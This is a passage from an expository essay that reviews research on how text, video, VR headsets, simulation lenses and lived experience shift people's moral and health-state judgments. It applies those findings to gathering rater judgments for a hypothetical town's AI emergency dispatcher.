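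Pucci and Gagliardi conclude that people generally choose the utilitarian option more often in virtual reality. They did not estimate an average gap or follow a formal protocol for a systematic review. The equipment ranged from desktop screens to headsets and rooms with images projected on the walls, so a simple average would not mean much. Maćkiewicz and colleagues ran two exploratory meta-analyses, which Pucci and Gagliardi take as evidence that the footbridge effect is robust.

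### Where the format made little difference

Some experiments found much smaller differences. The first of two experiments in *Simulating Moral Actions* (Francis, Terbeck and colleagues, 2017) used 15 dilemmas in which someone has to harm a person with their own physical force, for instance by stabbing. One group answered with a robotic arm, pushing it forward against a simulated soft object to do the harm or pulling it back to refuse. They made the utilitarian choice 54 percent of the time. The other group pressed keys to say what they would do, and made the utilitarian choice 41 percent of the time. With 20 people per group, the difference just missed statistical significance.

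Both groups read the dilemmas as text, and neither saw a bridge or a victim. The study compared pushing something with pressing a key, so its result isn't evidence that immersion has only a small effect. Pucci and Gagliardi list it as a comparison between virtual reality and a survey because Francis and colleagues call the arm a form of "haptic" virtual reality.

The best evidence of a small effect comes from Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019), in *How does the method change what we measure?* They asked people to drive towards two obstacles, which were animals or people of different ages and sexes, and choose which one to spare. In their first experiment, each of 85 participants made 20 choices in a realistic 3D street and 20 with text and simple markers in place of the street. About half wore a headset and had roughly four seconds for each choice, while the rest used a desktop screen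 with no time limit. Unlike the footbridge experiments, this design separates the effect of the scene's realism from that of the headset.

Choices were similar throughout. In both experiments, participants spared children about 90 percent of the time and the elderly about 10 percent of the time. The researchers could rule out a large effect of the headset on the preference for sparing women. Their estimates of its effect on the preference for sparing the young were too uncertain to rule much out, so although they found no difference, there may be one.

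The one exception was in the second experiment, with 93 people, where participants valued the elderly more in the realistic street than in text. Perhaps the word "elderly" reduces a person to their age, while a figure in the street has other features. Or perhaps the animated figures didn't look very old, as some participants had trouble telling them from other adults.

Sütfeld and colleagues offer a reason to expect less of a gap in traffic dilemmas. The footbridge dilemma pits a rule against killing against the number of lives saved, whereas their drivers mostly had to decide whom they valued more. A driver who stays in her lane still runs somebody over, so doing nothing may not feel innocent. The switch dilemma also leaves little room for a gap, because about 90 percent of people sacrifice the one worker in written surveys. Around 90 percent did the same in a headset study by Navarrete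 and colleagues (2012).

For the town, this suggests that the format matters most when the rater has to do something terrible herself. A rater who judges an AI system's recommendation is not pushing anyone, so the 53-point gap is a poor guide to how much a headset would change her judgment.

### When both groups only judge

In the footbridge dilemma, the headset group acted while the readers answered questions, so the groups differed in both medium and task. Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, avoided this by having all 457 participants, who were professional ethicists, rate how acceptable a driver's behaviour was on a scale from 1 to 10. About half read a short story, and the others watched a computer-animated clip of it on their own screens.

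The stories were ordinary. In one, a parent rushing a child to school comes to a yellow light. The researchers varied whether the parent was caring or abusive, whether the parent stopped or sped up, and whether the child arrived on time or missed school after a minor accident.

The format changed how the ethicists weighed character, accidents and rule-following. Viewers rated good characters 3.7 points higher than bad ones, while readers rated them only 1.1 points higher. Readers rated trips without an accident 2 points higher than trips with one, but viewers rated the two almost the same. Viewers rated drivers who obeyed the rules 1.7 points higher than drivers who broke them, while readers rated the rule-breakers 1.4 points higher.

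The last result is odd and contradicts an earlier study with similar materials. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that readers may have imagined circumstances that excused the violation. The clips may also have conveyed different information from the stories. Abuse by a parent may be harder to overlook when seen than when read about, and a minor bump may look more trivial on screen than it sounds in text. The researchers had to decide how to show such details in every clip, as would anyone who turned a paragraph about the AI dispatcher into a film.

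These clips were not immersive, and a second experiment that used a 360-degree projection had no text group for comparison. Still, the study shows that a visual format can change moral judgments even when nobody has to act, and that the change need not be towards judging by outcomes, although people might conclude that from the footbridge dilemma.

### Why more people push in the headset

The most common explanation is that the headset makes the victims visible. Psychologist Fiery Cushman distinguishes between the value people attach to an action, such as pushing someone, and the value they attach to its outcome. A reader mostly thinks about the awful act, while someone in a headset sees five people about to die and so gives the outcome more weight. When Terbeck and colleagues asked participants for their reasons, those in the headset more often said they had thought about the consequences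 for the people involved.

Participants in *Virtual Morality* can't have been moved by seeing the deaths, because each made a single choice and saw the deaths only afterwards. At most, they were moved by the sight of five people standing on the track. The victims' cries for help don't explain the choices either, since most of those who pushed the man did so before the shouting started. Maćkiewicz and colleagues directly varied how vivid the harm to the five was and found no significant shift in choices. The robotic arm also seemed to make people more willing to harm without showing them anyone, although that difference was small and uncertain.

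Another possibility is that pushing a man with a joystick doesn't feel like pushing a man. People who read the dilemma may imagine their hands on his back, and that may repel them. In their second experiment with touch, Francis and colleagues built a sculpture of a large person's back, with silicone skin under clothing and heated wires to make it warm. Participants wearing the headset could feel the back in front of them. If they pushed hard enough, it fell and the man in the scene fell too. Fourteen of the 25 participants, or 56 percent, pushed it.

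That is not significantly different from the 63.3 percent who had pushed with a joystick. But the researchers compared visitors at a public event with people they had tested earlier in a laboratory, and with groups this small the comparison could miss a difference of 20 points or more. Maćkiewicz and colleagues, using a different method, also found little difference between people who sacrificed the person on the bridge with a gesture (55 percent) and with a push (53 percent). So the missing physical contact probably isn't the main reason.

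Emotion does not explain the gap well either. Joshua Greene's influential theory is that strong emotion makes people refuse to do harm, while deliberate reasoning leads them to choose the option that saves more lives. Headsets do arouse people more than text does. In the experiment with the general public, heart rates rose by 5.6 beats per minute in the headset group and 1.5 among readers. Greene's theory would then predict that fewer people push in the headset, but more did.

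Studies disagree on how a participant's arousal relates to the choice to sacrifice one person. Navarrete and colleagues found that more aroused participants were less likely to make the sacrifice, Patil and colleagues found that they were more likely to, and Francis and colleagues found no relationship. The last result is weak evidence because the heart rate readings included the seconds when participants watched people die.

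Some people may treat the scene as a game. Francis and colleagues found that participants who played more video games were no more likely to push. They also had 40 people answer written dilemmas with either a joystick or keys, and the device made no difference. These tests don't rule out this possibility, because someone who never plays games can still think that nothing in a headset is real, and the gaming comparison involved only 20 to 30 people in each experiment.

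There is some evidence for and against the idea that people treat virtual dilemmas as a game. Niforatos and colleagues found that people interrogating a virtual terrorist who was plotting another attack chose physical torture far more often than people who read about him. They may have done so because they thought nobody would get hurt, or because they were angry. But Francis and colleagues cite a study in which people were less willing to risk their own lives for someone else in virtual reality than in text. If they had thought of it as a game, they should have been more willing, since dying in a game has no real consequences.

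The wording also differed between the formats. The text said that the stranger would die and the five workmen would be saved. The voice in the headset suggested pushing him but mentioned only saving people. Francis and colleagues acknowledge that this could have drawn attention away from the killing. The philosopher Erick Ramirez, whose criticisms Pucci and Gagliardi summarise, adds that a voice with no visible speaker makes the idea of pushing seem to come from somebody else. A participant might push because she thinks the experimenters want her to.

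Text dilemmas present their outcomes as certain, but readers may reasonably doubt them, for example that a man's body can stop a trolley. Carron, Blanc and Brigaud (2022), in *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment*, describe research by Körner and colleagues in which people found a sacrifice more appropriate when it seemed likely to work. Similarly, in Carron and colleagues' own dilemmas about scarce medical care, people were more willing to sacrifice someone when the action was plausible, but setting the dilemma in the pandemic made no difference.

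If seeing the scene in a headset makes it easier to believe that the man will stop the train, some of the footbridge gap comes from readers and headset users assuming different odds. Researchers could check by asking both groups how likely they thought the five were to survive.

### Judging and acting

A last explanation is that people tend to think about what society would approve of when they judge an action, and about their own situation when they take it. On this view, the people who read the footbridge dilemma and those who faced it in a headset were answering different questions.

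Asking readers what they would do, instead of what is acceptable, doesn't close the gap. In the general public experiment, exactly as many readers said they would push as said that pushing was acceptable. So if acting matters, the difference must come from the act itself, or something close to it, and not just from thinking about oneself. The robotic arm gives this idea some support. A cleaner test would have four groups, with people either reading or wearing a headset, and either judging or acting.

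Another disadvantage of collecting judgments from actions is that people can act by accident. In Terbeck and colleagues' study, some headset participants gave error or impulse as the reason for their choice, while none of those who read the text did.

Time pressure makes this worse. Samuel and colleagues (2020) gave people in a driving simulator two seconds to react. When they could hit either five pedestrians or one, only 43 percent spared the five. This is unlikely to reflect their considered moral views, because even when the other lane was empty, only 62.5 percent avoided the five. Sütfeld and colleagues also found that choices became less consistent with participants' usual preferences when the time limit fell from about 4 seconds to between 1.2 and 1.6. Limits of about four seconds did not seem to matter.

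Whether acted choices are better training data depends on what the AI system will do. In the 2017 paper, Sütfeld and colleagues argue that a self-driving car should follow the decisions people make in the same context, because moral intuitions vary so much with context. Their model, which gave each kind of obstacle a single value, predicted people's choices in a virtual reality headset well. But a car can use the milliseconds that a human driver wastes, and there is no reason for it to copy the mistakes people make in a hurry. The town's AI adviser has even less need for split-second choices, because it would have weeks to consider its recommendation.

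### Which format predicts real conduct

One possible standard for a good judgment is that it matches real behaviour. Nobody can test the footbridge dilemma against real behaviour, so researchers have studied smaller harms instead.

Bostyn and colleagues (2018) asked participants to decide whether to give one mouse a very painful electric shock to save five others. Carron and colleagues report that 84 percent of the people who faced the real decision chose to shock the mouse, while 66 percent of those given a hypothetical version predicted that they would.

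So people were more willing to do harm for the greater good than the written answers suggested, just as they were in the headset. The 18-point difference is also close to the 19 points that Patil and colleagues found between their simulation and text. This supports simulation only by analogy, because the comparison had no headset group and the harm was a shock to a mouse, not the death of a person. If the gap between what people say and what they do is usually about 18 points, the footbridge simulations with gaps of 50 points may have overstated people's willingness to do harm, and the text answers may be closer to what people would really do, but these numbers are not enough to tell.

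In a study by Gold and colleagues, participants watched an animation and could click a switch so that one child, rather than five, in a Ugandan orphanage would lose a meal. They saw photographs and short biographies of the children and were told that their decisions would affect an actual charity donation. More people clicked than said they would in a standard written trolley problem. But Carron and colleagues point out that the two cases differ in more than whether they are real, since it is easier to take away a child's meal than to kill a railway worker.

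The gap between what people say they would do and what they do extends beyond sacrifices for the greater good. Francis and colleagues cite work by FeldmanHall and colleagues (2012) on real and hypothetical moral choices as evidence that people often don't act as they say they will. All of this evidence is a reason to distrust written answers as predictions, but not yet a reason to trust choices made in virtual reality, which could be misleading in other ways.

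Pucci and Gagliardi describe a 2018 study in which Francis and colleagues gave the footbridge dilemma to paramedics and fire service commanders. They chose to sacrifice the man about as often as lay people did, and they too did so more often in the headset than in text. However, their heart rates rose less than lay people's, and they regretted the choice less afterwards. This suggests that a developer can't remove the effect of the format by recruiting experienced raters, although the result may be different for decisions that paramedics really make.

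Researchers could test this directly by giving the same dilemma to three groups, in text, in a headset and in reality, and checking whether the text or the headset choices come closer to the real ones. The mouse experiment would be a good candidate, since the real version already exists. It would show whether simulation predicts conduct better than text for one mild harm, and researchers could then try others.

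Ethics may limit how realistically serious dilemmas can be simulated. Ramirez and Scott LaBarge propose an equivalence principle, under which it is wrong to put someone through an experience in a simulation that feels real if it would be wrong to do so in reality. A convincing version of the flood, in which the rater's neighbour dies on the kitchen floor because no ambulance comes, might be wrong to show for this reason. The developer would then have to give up some of the realism that was the reason for using a headset.

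## Valuing a way of life from a description, a brief simulation, or years of living it

The footbridge dilemma is over within minutes, so a participant has no time to get used to her choice. An AI dispatcher would be part of the town's life for years, and after five years with it, a resident would know things about it that nobody can learn in one evening in a virtual kitchen. To learn how much those years matter, researchers need a situation that some people have lived with for a long time and that others can read about or try out for an hour. Many illnesses and disabilities fit this description, and health economists have been asking both groups about them for decades.

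### Measuring a condition in years of life

Economists who compare treatments want to put every state of health on one scale, where death is 0 and full health is 1. One method is the time trade-off. An interviewer asks someone to choose between living ten more years with badly damaged sight and living fewer years in full health. The interviewer varies the number of healthy years until the person can't decide between the two lives. If this happens at six years, the person would give up four years of life to keep their sight, and life with badly damaged sight gets a value of 6/10, or 0.6.

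Multiplying the value by time gives quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which health agencies use to compare treatments. Ten years at 0.6 count as six QALYs. A drug that raised the value to 0.8 for those ten years would add two QALYs.

The method suits a comparison of formats because people can answer the question after reading a paragraph about a condition, imitating it for an hour or living with it for twenty years. The answers aren't perfectly comparable, though, because a patient gives up years of the life she has, while a healthy person gives up years of a life she is imagining. And someone who thinks it is always wrong to trade away years of life will value every condition at 1, however much she suffers from it.

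### Damaged sight for an hour

Age-related macular degeneration damages the centre of the retina. Patients keep their side vision but find it hard or impossible to read, drive or recognise faces. Healthy people may not be able to picture this from a description, so Czoski-Murray, Carlton and colleagues (2009), in *Valuing condition specific health states using simulation contact lenses*, had them wear contact lenses that simulate the sight loss.

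Researchers recruited 108 people around Sheffield and had contact lenses made with a black dot in the middle, in three sizes. An optometrist gave each participant eye drops that narrow the pupil, so that the lenses would affect everyone in much the same way. Participants wore each pair in random order. With each pair, they walked around the room, watched television, and tried to read a newspaper, a large-print book and the label on a food tin, then answered the time trade-off question with the lenses still in. The researchers compared their answers with those of patients in an earlier study, who had valued their own lives.

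| Vision in the better eye | Healthy people wearing the lenses | Patients valuing their own lives |
|---|---|---|
| 20/40 or better | 0.706 | 0.757 |
| 20/40 to 20/80 | 0.681 | 0.688 |
| 20/80 to 20/400 | 0.511 | 0.665 |
| 20/400 or worse | 0.314 | 0.613 |

(With 20/400 vision, a person has to stand 20 feet from something that most people can make out from 400.)

At the worst level, the lens wearers would have given up nearly seven years in ten to escape the condition, and the patients about four. At the two milder levels the groups hardly differed. Czoski-Murray and colleagues fitted a straight line to each group's answers, using a scale on which each unit of vision loss means that letters have to be ten times larger to be readable. The value fell by 0.359 per unit among the lens wearers and by 0.087 among the patients. When the researchers took age into account, the patients' slope shrank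 to 0.036, too small to distinguish from zero. So among people who had the disease, losing more sight made little difference to how much they valued their lives.

The patients had also filled in two general health questionnaires, which researchers convert into values using the preferences of the general public. For the patients with the worst vision, one questionnaire gave a value of 0.233 and the other, the EQ-5D, gave 0.695. The EQ-5D asks about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety, but not about sight. What a description includes can matter as much as who judges it. Similarly, readers may judge the AI dispatcher very differently depending on whether a paragraph that gives its response times also describes what it is like to talk to a synthetic voice.

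The study had no group that read a description of macular degeneration and valued it by the same method, so how much the lenses changed people's judgments compared with text is unknown. The closest available comparison is the 0.233 figure, which is lower than the lens wearers' value. But the public preferences behind it came from a different method, in which people choose between a condition and a gamble, so the two figures may not be comparable.

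### Order, slipping lenses and young volunteers

The lens wearers' figures also have weaknesses. The researchers wrote to 2,000 random addresses but recruited only 42 people that way. The other 66 participants were mostly friends, relatives and colleagues of those 42. The average age was 32, so some participants may have imagined that losing their central vision would end their careers. Some also found the lenses uncomfortable, and may not have managed to ignore this as the researchers had asked.

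The lenses sometimes slipped, which moved the dot away from the line of sight. In 41 of 311 cases, people wearing them could still see at 20/40 or better. Czoski-Murray and colleagues therefore grouped the answers by how well people could actually see rather than by which lens they wore.

The effect of lens order is harder to dismiss. People who started with the strongest lens gave values 0.18 to 0.20 higher, on average, than people who went from the mildest to the strongest. Perhaps those who started with the mildest lens compared it with their normal sight, while those who started with the strongest found the others a relief. This difference is about two thirds as large as the gap between wearers and patients at the worst level of vision.

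The researchers corrected for order by shifting everyone's answers to match those of the people who had gone from mildest to strongest, one of the sequences that produced low values. Judging by the size of the corrections, this lowered the average by about 0.07. With a different baseline, the wearers' values would have been somewhat higher, though still lower than the patients'. A developer who shows raters several simulated versions of the town would also have to choose a baseline order, and that choice could easily go unnoticed.

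### From the lenses to the price of a drug

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends which treatments the health service in England should pay for. It normally relies on public valuations of health states described by questionnaires like the EQ-5D, but these questionnaires are insensitive to sight problems. *Simulation contact lenses for AMD health state utility values in NICE appraisals* (Butt, Crossland and colleagues, 2014) reports that NICE instead used the lens wearers' values when it appraised ranibizumab, a drug for macular degeneration and diabetic swelling of the retina. Novartis, which supplied the drug, had paid for the lens study and employed one of its authors.

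The lens wearers' steeper line favours the drug. On that line, a year with 20/80 vision instead of 20/500 is worth an extra 0.29 of a healthy year, compared with 0.07 on the patients' line. The difference in the actual appraisals was smaller because the alternative values came from different patients. For the diabetic condition, estimates of the cost of one quality-adjusted life year ran from £16,585 to £39,712 with the lens wearers' values and from £21,504 to £50,879 with values Brown had collected from patients. NICE's threshold is generally between £20,000 and £30,000, so the choice of whose values to use could decide whether people got the drug.

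Butt and colleagues argue that the lenses don't reproduce the disease at all. A contact lens sits on the front of the eye, where light from every part of the scene reaches every part of the surface. Some of that light gets past the dot, so a complete image still forms on the retina, but it is darker and more blurred. In advanced macular degeneration, part of the retina has stopped working, which leaves a blind spot wherever the person looks. The researchers put a similar lens on five people with normal sight, including three of the researchers themselves, and mapped the sensitivity of the central retina. Sensitivity dropped across the whole area, but nobody had a blind spot.

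The test isn't conclusive about the worst state, because the five volunteers kept much better vision than the people who gave 0.314, and the researchers apparently didn't use the eye drops. But the optical argument doesn't depend on the volunteers, and it seems sound.

Butt and colleagues infer that NICE underestimated how bad macular degeneration is. In Brown's data, patients with this disease valued their lives at 0.62, while patients with cataracts and equally sharp vision gave 0.71, so a blind spot seems to be worse than a general blur. If that's right, a lens that better matched what patients see would have led wearers to give even lower values. That would probably have widened the gap between them and the patients, whose values were already almost twice as high.

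### Whose health the wearer is judging

Aballéa and Tsuchiya's earlier study, *Seeing and doing* (2007), had a different problem. They gave 33 people large plastic spectacles that imitated the mild, severe and post-operative stages of a progressive eye disease. Participants wore each pair for about a minute while they walked around and looked at books and out of the window, and they could take the spectacles off before valuing the state.

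The researchers asked the first 19 people to imagine having poor sight but otherwise perfect health. Some of those who had other health problems couldn't do it. People seldom report this difficulty when they read a description, perhaps because it is easier to imagine being somebody else while reading than while looking through the spectacles and feeling one's own symptoms.

For the other 14, Aballéa and Tsuchiya changed the question. Suppose a man with a bad hip thinks ten years in his present health are worth eight in full health, which puts his present health at 0.8. He also thinks ten years with both the bad hip and poor sight are worth five with the bad hip alone. Those five years are worth four in full health, so the two conditions together come to 0.4. Adding back the 0.2 lost to the hip gives 0.6 for poor sight alone.

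This assumes that the losses add up. With the new question, the average value of the mild state rose from 0.56 to 0.76 and that of the severe state from 0.30 to 0.50. The groups were tiny and the researchers had not assigned people to them at random, so the exact size of the change means little. Still, a rater's own health and history would also affect her judgments in the virtual kitchen, and someone with heart disease will judge an ambulance service as a person who expects to need it.

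### Onset without adaptation

Patients probably value their lives more than lens wearers expect because they have had time to adapt. A patient who has had the disease for six years may own a magnifier, listen to the news on the radio and have taken up singing. She has learned skills and found people who help, and some of her goals have changed. A short simulation reproduces the vision loss but leaves no time for these changes, because the wearer is asked what such a life is worth only minutes after failing to read a newspaper.

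Impact bias is the tendency to overestimate how strongly and how long an event will affect us. The psychologist Arielle Silverman, who has been blind since birth, suspected that blindfolding people would worsen this bias. She tested the idea with Jason Gwinn and Leaf Van Boven in two experiments published in 2015, which she describes in *The Perils of Playing Blind*. Some students spent about 30 minutes blindfolded, pouring water into a glass, sorting coins and finding their way around a building. Others did the same tasks without a blindfold, watched videos of people doing them blindfolded, or only heard an explanation.

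Afterwards, 52 percent of the blindfolded students thought the average blind person was less able to live independently than the average sighted person, compared with 32 percent of the others. They also thought blind people felt more fear, anger and confusion from day to day, much the same feelings they had just had under the blindfold.

The students also drew graphs of how limited they expected to be over the first three years if they went blind. Silverman (2017) explains in *The Impact of Disability Simulations* that almost everyone rated the initial limitation at 9 or 10 out of 10. The blindfolded students expected the limitation to ease more slowly, and they still expected to be more limited after three years than the other students did. Half an hour of wearing a blindfold had therefore changed their predictions about the third year, even though it gave them no information about that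 period.

The experiments measured a difference between groups, which doesn't show which group was closer to the truth. Silverman's case that the blindfolded students were wrong rests on other evidence, such as a survey of 500 blind adults whose average life satisfaction was well above the midpoint of the scale. She has been an active member of an organisation that campaigns for blind people, though she stayed away from the sessions so that her presence wouldn't influence the answers.

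Other simulations have had similar effects. In *Crip for a day* (2017), Nario-Redmond, Gospodinov and Cobb had 60 students try activities such as lip-reading with earplugs in, collecting lunch in a wheelchair or reading text written backwards. In a second experiment, 50 students went through simulations of low vision, hearing loss and dyslexia. In both, students felt more confused, embarrassed and helpless afterwards. They also felt warmer towards disabled people, but were no more likely to volunteer to improve access on campus. The researchers compared the students' answers only with their own from before the simulation, so some of the change may come from answering the same questions twice.

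Simulation sometimes leads people to help. In a 1972 experiment that Silverman describes, students who had spent 25 minutes in a wheelchair were still more willing to assist a disabled person four months later. But the research overall is inconclusive, and she cites a 2007 meta-analysis that found few rigorous studies, most of which showed no effect. A simulation may also make people both kinder and less accurate in their judgments, because pity can have both effects.

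A simulation can also teach a bit of adaptation. In *Instilling positive beliefs about disabilities*, Silverman, Pitonyak and colleagues (2018) tested such a simulation with 32 students of occupational and physical therapy. Some of them learned to move from a chair into a wheelchair and to make a sandwich with their weaker hand, using special aids that made the tasks easy enough for beginners to finish. Afterwards, these students thought that people with such disabilities felt happier and healthier than they had believed before (Silverman, 2017, *Disability Simulations*). A control activity did not change students' estimates.

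This is a small pilot study, and its result is less reassuring than it looks. Students who got frustrated concluded that disabled people's lives were frustrating, while those who succeeded concluded that these lives were better than expected. Both groups may have judged years of someone else's life by their own half-hour experience. If raters do the same, a developer can raise or lower their verdict on the AI dispatcher by making the first emergency call go smoothly or badly, and the raters would not learn from either call how the town copes after six years.

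### Why many economists still prefer the public's values

Patients know their condition best, but most agencies that decide which treatments to fund ask the general public. One reason, given in *A Generalized Measurement Model to Quantify Health*, is that the public pays. Another is that patients may exaggerate how bad their condition is to get treatment funded. A more troubling reason is that patients' adaptation to their condition may not be entirely good. *Whom should we ask?*, a review of the arguments on both sides, lists several versions of this objection. Some patients may find it too painful to admit how bad things are. Others may be like the "happy slave" of the philosophical literature, who is content and even prefers slavery to freedom, though this does not justify slavery.

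The time trade-off doesn't distinguish between these kinds of adaptation. A man who has learned to get around with a cane and a man who has stopped expecting to leave the house may both value their health at 0.7. Most people would call the first man's adaptation an achievement, while the second man's looks like another loss.

Using patients' values can also disadvantage patients. If they value life with very poor sight at 0.613 rather than 0.314, restoring their sight gains much less on this scale. A health service that followed the scale strictly would therefore spend less on patients who had coped better.

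A middle position is to ask the public but make sure that it is well informed, and Czoski-Murray and colleagues offer the lenses as a way of doing this. The disability experiments raise the question of whether an hour with lenses informs people or misleads them. Karimi, Brazier and Paisley (2017) propose a way to check in *Are preferences over health states informed?* They asked 62 members of the public how ill health would affect people's activities, enjoyment, independence, relationships and fear of being a burden, and count the public as informed if these expectations match what patients report. This separates knowing what a life is like from deciding how much it is worth. If a lens wearer correctly predicts what patients can and can't do but still values the condition less than they do, she disagrees with them about what matters, whereas if she predicts it wrongly, more information might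 change her mind.

Patients and the public may also disagree partly because they are asked different questions. *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values* describes a meta-analysis in which the two groups gave almost identical values when both judged hypothetical states, though patients gave lower values when the method was the time trade-off. Patients gave higher values than the public when they judged their own condition and the public judged a hypothetical one. Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011), in *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, suspect that most of the reported differences come from the measurement methods. If they are right, the table above exaggerates the distance between the two groups' values, partly because one group was asked about its own life and the other about an imaginary one.

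The same dispute would arise over residents of the town who are content after ten years with the AI dispatcher. They may have learned what to tell it so that help arrives sooner, or they may have given up on reaching a human. A developer who records only their approval would treat both cases the same in training.

### Experiences that change the person who judges

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that for some choices the problem is more basic than poor information. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she distinguishes two ways an experience can transform someone. It can teach her something she could not have learned without having it, such as what a durian tastes like, or it can change what she cares about. Having a first child usually does both, as would becoming a vampire, Paul's best-known example.

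Her argument starts from the usual account of rational choice, in which a person assigns a value to each possible outcome, weights it by its probability and picks the option with the highest average. If an outcome's value depends on what it is like to live it, and the person cannot know that beforehand, they have no value to put into the calculation. If the experience will also change their preferences, they may value the same life differently before and after it, and the calculation includes no rule for choosing between the two valuations.

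Asking people who have already made the change doesn't settle the question. In Paul's story, all the vampires recommend becoming a vampire, but they are judging with vampires' preferences. Economists have a similar worry about patients who have adapted, but Paul assumes only that the new preferences are different, without assuming they are worse. She suggests that people can choose such a life to discover what it is like and who they will become, instead of pretending to know whether they will enjoy it.

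Richard Pettigrew and other philosophers reply that ordinary decision theory can handle this kind of ignorance. Someone who doesn't know how much she would value parenthood can assign probabilities to several possible values, based on what parents report. This answers the first difficulty well but helps less with the second, because better probabilities for her future preferences don't tell her how much weight to give them against her present ones. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes giving weight to both past and future selves, but someone still has to choose the weights.

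Most features of the AI dispatcher are not transformative in Paul's sense. Anyone who has waited for an ambulance knows why two minutes matter. But people who grow up never asking a human being for help in an emergency might come to care less about human attention in general, and a rater who visits the kitchen for an hour would then be judging their lives by preferences they don't share. A more realistic headset wouldn't solve this. If it changed the rater's preferences, the developer would still have to decide whether to rely on her old preferences or her new ones.

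### Asking someone who has been there

Another person's report can help people predict how they will feel about an ordinary experience. In *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009), Daniel Gilbert and colleagues asked female students to predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some saw the man's photograph and a profile he had written. Others learned only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him, and their predictions were more accurate. A second experiment, in which students predicted how they would feel about a peer's evaluation of them, gave the same result. Yet participants in both experiments thought information about the event itself would be the better guide.

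The likely explanation is that people's reactions are more alike than they think, and that a reaction reflects whatever mattered, including details nobody would have thought to put in a profile. A student with a photograph still has to imagine the date, and she may imagine it wrongly. A rater who reads about the town is like the student reading the profile, while a rater in the headset sees much more but still has to imagine the rest, as the student does with the photograph.

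The finding has limits. The first experiment had only 25 participants, all the events were short, and the students giving the reports were much like those making the predictions. A speed date also doesn't change anyone's preferences, but living with a condition may. The longer someone lives with it, the more she knows about it and the more it may have changed her, so the people who know the most may also be the least like the person asking.

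People who live with blindness or macular degeneration can describe it, and a simulation could add their reports to the hour with the lenses. Nobody can report on living in a town that has never existed. A rater can say what a simulation of the town was like, but she hasn't lived there for six years, and a language model playing a contented resident would be drawing on what people have written about other lives.

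Some people have lived with parts of the system, such as callers who have dealt with automated systems in a crisis or residents of places where services changed quickly. Their reports would be worth collecting as evidence about those parts, but they describe places where a caller can still insist on speaking to a person. If a town adopted the system, developers could survey its residents after one year and again after ten to learn whether the earlier judgments from text or from the headset were more accurate. The results would come too late to inform the first town's decision, but later towns could use them.

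## Showing people future places, technologies and societies

Councils and companies often have to ask people about things that do not exist yet, such as a replanted street or a driverless taxi, so they use descriptions, pictures and simulations. Researchers have sometimes compared these formats by showing each to a different group and asking every group the same question. Most of the careful comparisons concern places, and fewer concern new technologies. For whole societies, researchers are still working out whether such experiments are informative.

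### A coastline in numbers and from the air

Economists often value a place with a choice experiment. People choose repeatedly between options that differ in several features and in price, and the economists infer from these choices how much people value each feature. AI developers fit reward models to raters' comparisons in much the same way.

In *Reducing gain–loss asymmetry*, Bateman, Day and colleagues (2009) ran a choice experiment about Holme, a low-lying part of the Norfolk coast in England. Holme has a freshwater nature reserve, farmland, and mudflats that the sea covers at high tide, and the amount of each depends largely on spending on sea defences. The researchers asked 288 students to compare the present mix with 16 alternatives, one at a time. Each alternative added between £1 and £30 to the annual water bill.

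All the students first saw the same maps and photographs. One group then read each alternative as a number of hectares, a second watched a computer-generated flight over the landscape, and a third got both. Bateman and colleagues call the flight virtual reality, but the students watched it on an ordinary monitor and couldn't steer.

| Presentation | Value of gaining a hectare of reserve | Value of not losing a hectare | Difference |
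|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | £0.22 | £0.93 | £0.71 |
| Flight | £0.15 | £0.49 | £0.35 |
| Both | £0.14 | £0.53 | £0.39 |

People usually value losing something more than gaining the same thing. In this experiment the difference was about half as large among students who saw the flight as among those given only the numbers, almost entirely because they put a lower value on losses. The three groups did not differ significantly in how they valued gains. Students who saw the flight also chose less erratically. The random part of students' choices had a variance of 1.46 with the flight alone, 1.20 with the flight and the numbers, and 1.94 with the numbers alone.

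Bateman and colleagues explain this by "evaluability", meaning how easily people can tell whether a quantity is large or small. Few people know what 50 hectares look like. A cut in the reserve from 93 hectares to 43 may sound drastic in writing, but people viewing it from the air can see that a good deal of the reserve is left. People who can't tell how bad a loss is may overvalue it to be safe.

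On average, the two groups that saw the flight still valued losses at more than three times gains, compared with about four times in the group that had only numbers, although the difference between gains and losses was no longer statistically significant in the flight groups. The flight may have made every change look smaller without doing much to correct the imbalance between losses and gains. Nobody knows whether a lost hectare is really worth 93 pence or 49 pence a year to these students.

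Pictures can also leave out what matters about a place. The students disliked having more mudflats, although Bateman and colleagues point out that these are valuable habitat for creatures most people don't know or care about. A viewer sees only mud from the air, but a written description could include what lives in it.

### A street on paper, on video and in a headset

In *Can immersive virtual reality increase respondents' certainty in discrete choice experiments?*, Mokas, Lizin and colleagues (2021) asked 180 people to choose between designs for an invented but typical Flemish street. The designs varied in their trees, their planters, whether one or both sides had greenery, and a monthly tax of €5 to €50. A third of the participants read the options, a third watched 18-second videos, and a third moved around the street in a headset. Each person made 12 choices between two new designs and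 leaving the street as it was, and rated how certain they were from 1 to 10.

Headset users were on average 0.35 points more certain than readers. The differences between text and video and between video and headset were smaller and not significant. Mokas and colleagues also estimated how consistent each group's choices were, setting the readers' figure at 1. The figure was 1.01 for video and 1.32 for the headset. They report both as statistically significant, but they appear to have tested whether the figures differ from zero, when they should have tested whether they differ from 1. Neither differs significantly from 1. However, when they fitted a separate model to each group, it fitted the headset users' choices best, so the headset may well have made people somewhat more consistent.

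The format had a much larger effect on what people wanted. Readers would pay €10.69 a month for many trees with low canopies and €3.70 for many with high ones, while headset users would pay more for the high canopies (€9.90) than for the low ones (€5.57). All three groups valued greenery on both sides of the street most, and the format made no significant difference to how much they would pay for it.

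Mokas and colleagues concede that people might have been reacting to how nice the tall trees looked next to the short ones. They argue that a headset should still reveal preferences more accurately if the virtual street fairly represents the plan. But the experiment could not show that the street did so. If the designers made the tall trees look better than real ones would, headset users would have been more certain of answers that reflected their preferences less accurately.

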